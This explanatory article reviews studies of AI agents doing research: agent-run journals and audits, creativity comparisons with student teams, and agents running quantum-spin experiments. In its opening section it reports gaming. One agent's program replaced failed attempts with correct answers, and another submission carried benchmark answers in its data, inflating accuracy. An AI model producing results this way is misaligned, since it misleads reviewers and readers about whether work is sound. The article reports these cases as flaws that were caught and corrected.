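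Most of the studies were experiments on small language models, so agents could check each other's numbers by running code, and they did this well. Audits recomputed the main results from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 publicly corrected their own claims before the studies came out.

One laboratory started a journal with agents as editors and referees. When the referees went offline because their computing credit ran out, the agent editor read the code behind three submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious flaw in each. One program, for example, replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found benchmark answers in the data and withdrew the paper. Without those answers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer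 statistically significant.

Referees that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they also made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions mentioned the problem. Their objections were therefore almost useless for judging whether a paper was sound.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned a study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees' ratings therefore gave some indication of which criticisms mattered, but not a reliable one.

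The agents were also weak at interpreting results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect. This is a basic mistake, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect, and it can lead to a wrong conclusion even when the study's numbers are correct.

### New concepts in 20% of studies and 90% of papers

The agents' largest topic was continual learning, or teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Maier reports that Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 human-written papers accepted by major conferences in 2025 and 2026. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or type of problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. 76% of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the best existing one, compared with 11% of the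 agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test that the agents had built themselves.

The comparison is harsh on the agents, however, because conferences select for novelty. Suppose that half of all the papers people submit introduce something new, and that reviewers accept 45% of those and 5% of the rest. Then 90% of accepted papers would introduce something new. If the agents' studies went through the same selection, their share would rise from 20% to 69%. These acceptance rates are hypothetical, and the agents would still be behind, but much of the gap could come from comparing all of the agents' studies with only the papers that reviewers accepted.

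A second comparison used 202 of the agents' studies and 202 human preprints that dated from the same months and had not been selected by conferences. Two Gemini models scored them out of 10 with the authorship hidden. The human papers scored only 0.39 points higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance, while the agents' papers scored about two points higher on experimental rigour. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) accordingly describes the agents' research as more rigorous. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The Gemini judges also read only text, and other AI judges in the same project failed a basic test with scrambled words.

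The agents rarely built long lines of work on each other's results, and their chains of citations were no longer than chance would produce. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores followed an early leader instead of exploring alternatives.

The method that leads early may not be the best one in the end. Suppose one method quickly reaches a score of 60 but can never exceed 65, while another starts at 40 and could reach 80 after a week of work. If ten agents compare scores on the first evening, all ten may choose the first method and never learn what the second could do. Agents working separately would be more likely to try both.

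### Ideas from agents and from students

*A Society of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests that agents are short of new ideas, but *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The study compared 4,541 ideas from teams of agents with 341 from teams of people on six problems, including plastic waste, employees quitting, and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say the word "sorry".

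Five trained human judges scored each idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from. An AI model had first rewritten every idea in the same style, in about 100 words, so that the writing would not reveal its origin. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score.

| Average score | Novelty | Usefulness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
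| Teams of people | 0.309 | 0.569 | 0.151 |
| Teams of agents | 0.532 | 0.583 | 0.297 |

The agents' ideas scored an average of 1.50 standard deviations higher on creativity than the people's ideas (Cohen's $d$). If both sets of scores followed bell curves of the same width, a random idea from the agents would score higher than a random idea from the people about 86% of the time. Nearly all of the advantage came from novelty.

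The people were not specialists in any of these problems. Hu and colleagues recruited 462 of them, mainly through university and college mailing lists, and paid each £15 for about an hour. Their average age was 28, and just over half were students. Each team had up to 12 minutes to settle on one idea. An engineer with twenty years of supply chain experience might do much better, especially with more time.

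The judges rated how novel each idea was compared with the others in the study, not whether anyone had proposed it before. In one highly rated conversation about plastic waste, the agents moved from economic incentives to blockchain, then to biotechnology and living organisms. If a team proposes bacteria that eat plastic, the idea may stand out among a hundred suggestions about recycling, although biologists have studied such bacteria for years. A language model is trained on text from far more fields than most students have read about, so it can score well by repeating known ideas that the others in the pool did not propose. Because the problems were invented, the agents are less likely to have copied whole answers, but parts of those answers could still be old. The usefulness ratings are also opinions, since nobody tried out the ideas.

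Discussion between agents accounts for only part of their lead over human teams. Single agents running the reasoning model o3 at its highest setting scored 0.306, twice the human teams' score. The best kind of team made up of these agents scored 0.345, so single agents achieved about four-fifths of the lead over people without any teamwork. The comparison slightly favours the agent teams, because 0.345 is the highest of several team averages and so is partly luck.

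The benefit of discussion depended on the model. Teams of GPT-4.1 agents scored 0.212 when they proposed and rated ideas without discussing them, and 0.308 when they repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the existing ones. A single GPT-4.1 agent scored 0.253, so part of this gain only brought the teams back up to the level of one agent. With o3, the score was 0.322 without discussion and between 0.322 and 0.345 with it. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already do something like this discussion internally before they answer. If so, debate may add less to new ideas as models improve. Six GPT-4.1 agents did no better than three.

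### An experiment that the agents refused to believe

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that could test their ideas through physical experiments. A laboratory in Yokohama connected the agents to an instrument used to study defects in diamond. Each defect has a quantum property called spin, which scientists can control with microwave pulses and read from the light the diamond gives off. The defects all respond slightly differently, and the instrument measures only their average.

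Several agents proposed research questions without seeing each other's work, and a lead agent accepted or rejected them. In about 30 hours, it rejected 75 proposals because they were already known, illogical, trivial or untestable. The same few ideas accounted for 52 of 56 fresh proposals until another agent noticed the repetition and banned them. The next nine proposals explored seven directions that nobody had tried.

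The lead agent then picked out one of its rejects as promising, explained what was wrong with it, and accepted a revised version. The question was how many sequences of pulses one has to measure to predict the average response to every sequence of up to $L$ pulses, if the pulses differ only in phase, meaning the point in the wave's cycle at which they start. The proposal showed that $8L^2 + 6L + 1$ measurements are always enough. The lead agent proved that the exact minimum is

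$$L^2 + 1,$$

which reduces the number for three pulses from 91 to 10.

In the smallest case, a single pulse, the phase makes no difference to the result, so two measurements are enough, one without the pulse and one with it. With two pulses, the response rises and falls like a wave as the difference between their phases changes. Finding the wave's average, height and position takes three more measurements, for a total of five.

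The proof assumes that each defect responds to every pulse in a sequence in the same way, so the agents needed an experiment to test whether the formula works in a real diamond. They planned to measure some sequences and use the formula to predict four others. The lead agent rejected the first design because ordinary interpolation between the measurements would have predicted the same four results, so correct predictions would not have been evidence for the new formula. In the second design, which started from ten measured sequences, the formula and interpolation gave different predictions.

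The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria that the lead agent had set in advance, but two control measurements failed. Shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount made a difference when it should not have. The agent in charge of the instrument found that the signal had drifted up by 7.6% during the morning, then jumped another 2.9% at 11:48, just as someone switched on the lights in the room. The lead agent declared the run inconclusive, even though the result matched its prediction.

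The agents reordered the measurements so that drift would affect them all equally, kept the same criteria, and reran the experiment for six hours. The formula predicted $39.7 \pm 1.3$ for a combination of the four responses, and interpolation predicted zero. The measured value was $40.0 \pm 0.4$.

Here criticism clearly changed what the agents did, preventing a pointless experiment and stopping them from claiming success too early. People built the apparatus, described it to the agents and set safety limits, but the agents chose the question and did the research. The formula covers more cases than the experiment, which tested only four sequences of three pulses. The claim that fewer measurements would not be enough depends on the proof.

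The evidence that the formula is new comes mainly from the agents' own literature search, including a comparison with the five closest works. Mansouri and colleagues also describe one successful study and don't compare it with a run by a single agent or a run without the critics.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies asking for different things. The creativity study asked for one novel and useful idea, and nobody had to make it work. For an idea to count as new at a machine-learning conference, a researcher usually has to turn it into a method, make it work and show that it beats the alternatives. Agents could be good at proposing ideas but poor at developing them. They beat the best existing solutions only 11% of the time, which suggests that many of them never got as far as developing an idea.

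The rules the agents worked under may matter as much as their abilities. In the society of 936 agents, negative results came to earn the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of studies reported support for their main hypothesis. This encourages honesty, but it also lets an agent earn full credit for a careful test of a minor question. The lead agent in Yokohama, by contrast, rejected anything minor or already known. Running the same models under both sets of rules would show how much of the shortage of new ideas comes from the models.

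Groups also need a way to keep their ideas varied. Agents in Yokohama converged on a few ideas even though they could not see each other's proposals, so hiding the leader's score would not have been enough. Banning the repeated ideas worked better. In the teams that gained from sharing verified progress, each agent had to claim a different approach at the start, which gave similar protection.

Criticism between agents seems to help most when it leads to a test. *QuantumMatterExplorer* (2026) says earlier work has repeatedly found that an agent proposing ideas and a sceptical critic together produce stronger proposals than one agent alone, but it cites only one earlier work for this. In the agents' journal, half of the major criticisms failed when somebody turned them into code. In Yokohama, the critics decided what to measure, and measurements on the diamond showed whether the prediction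 was right.

Agents may still disagree about a result after measuring it. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes ten thousand agents given the single task of improving how language models train. The agents compete for computing power by applying for grants, which other agents review, and a human "mayor" allocates the resources. One of the agents' laboratories reported a way to reach the same quality with about 30% less computing power. Other laboratories in the society tested the method and do not yet agree on whether it works.
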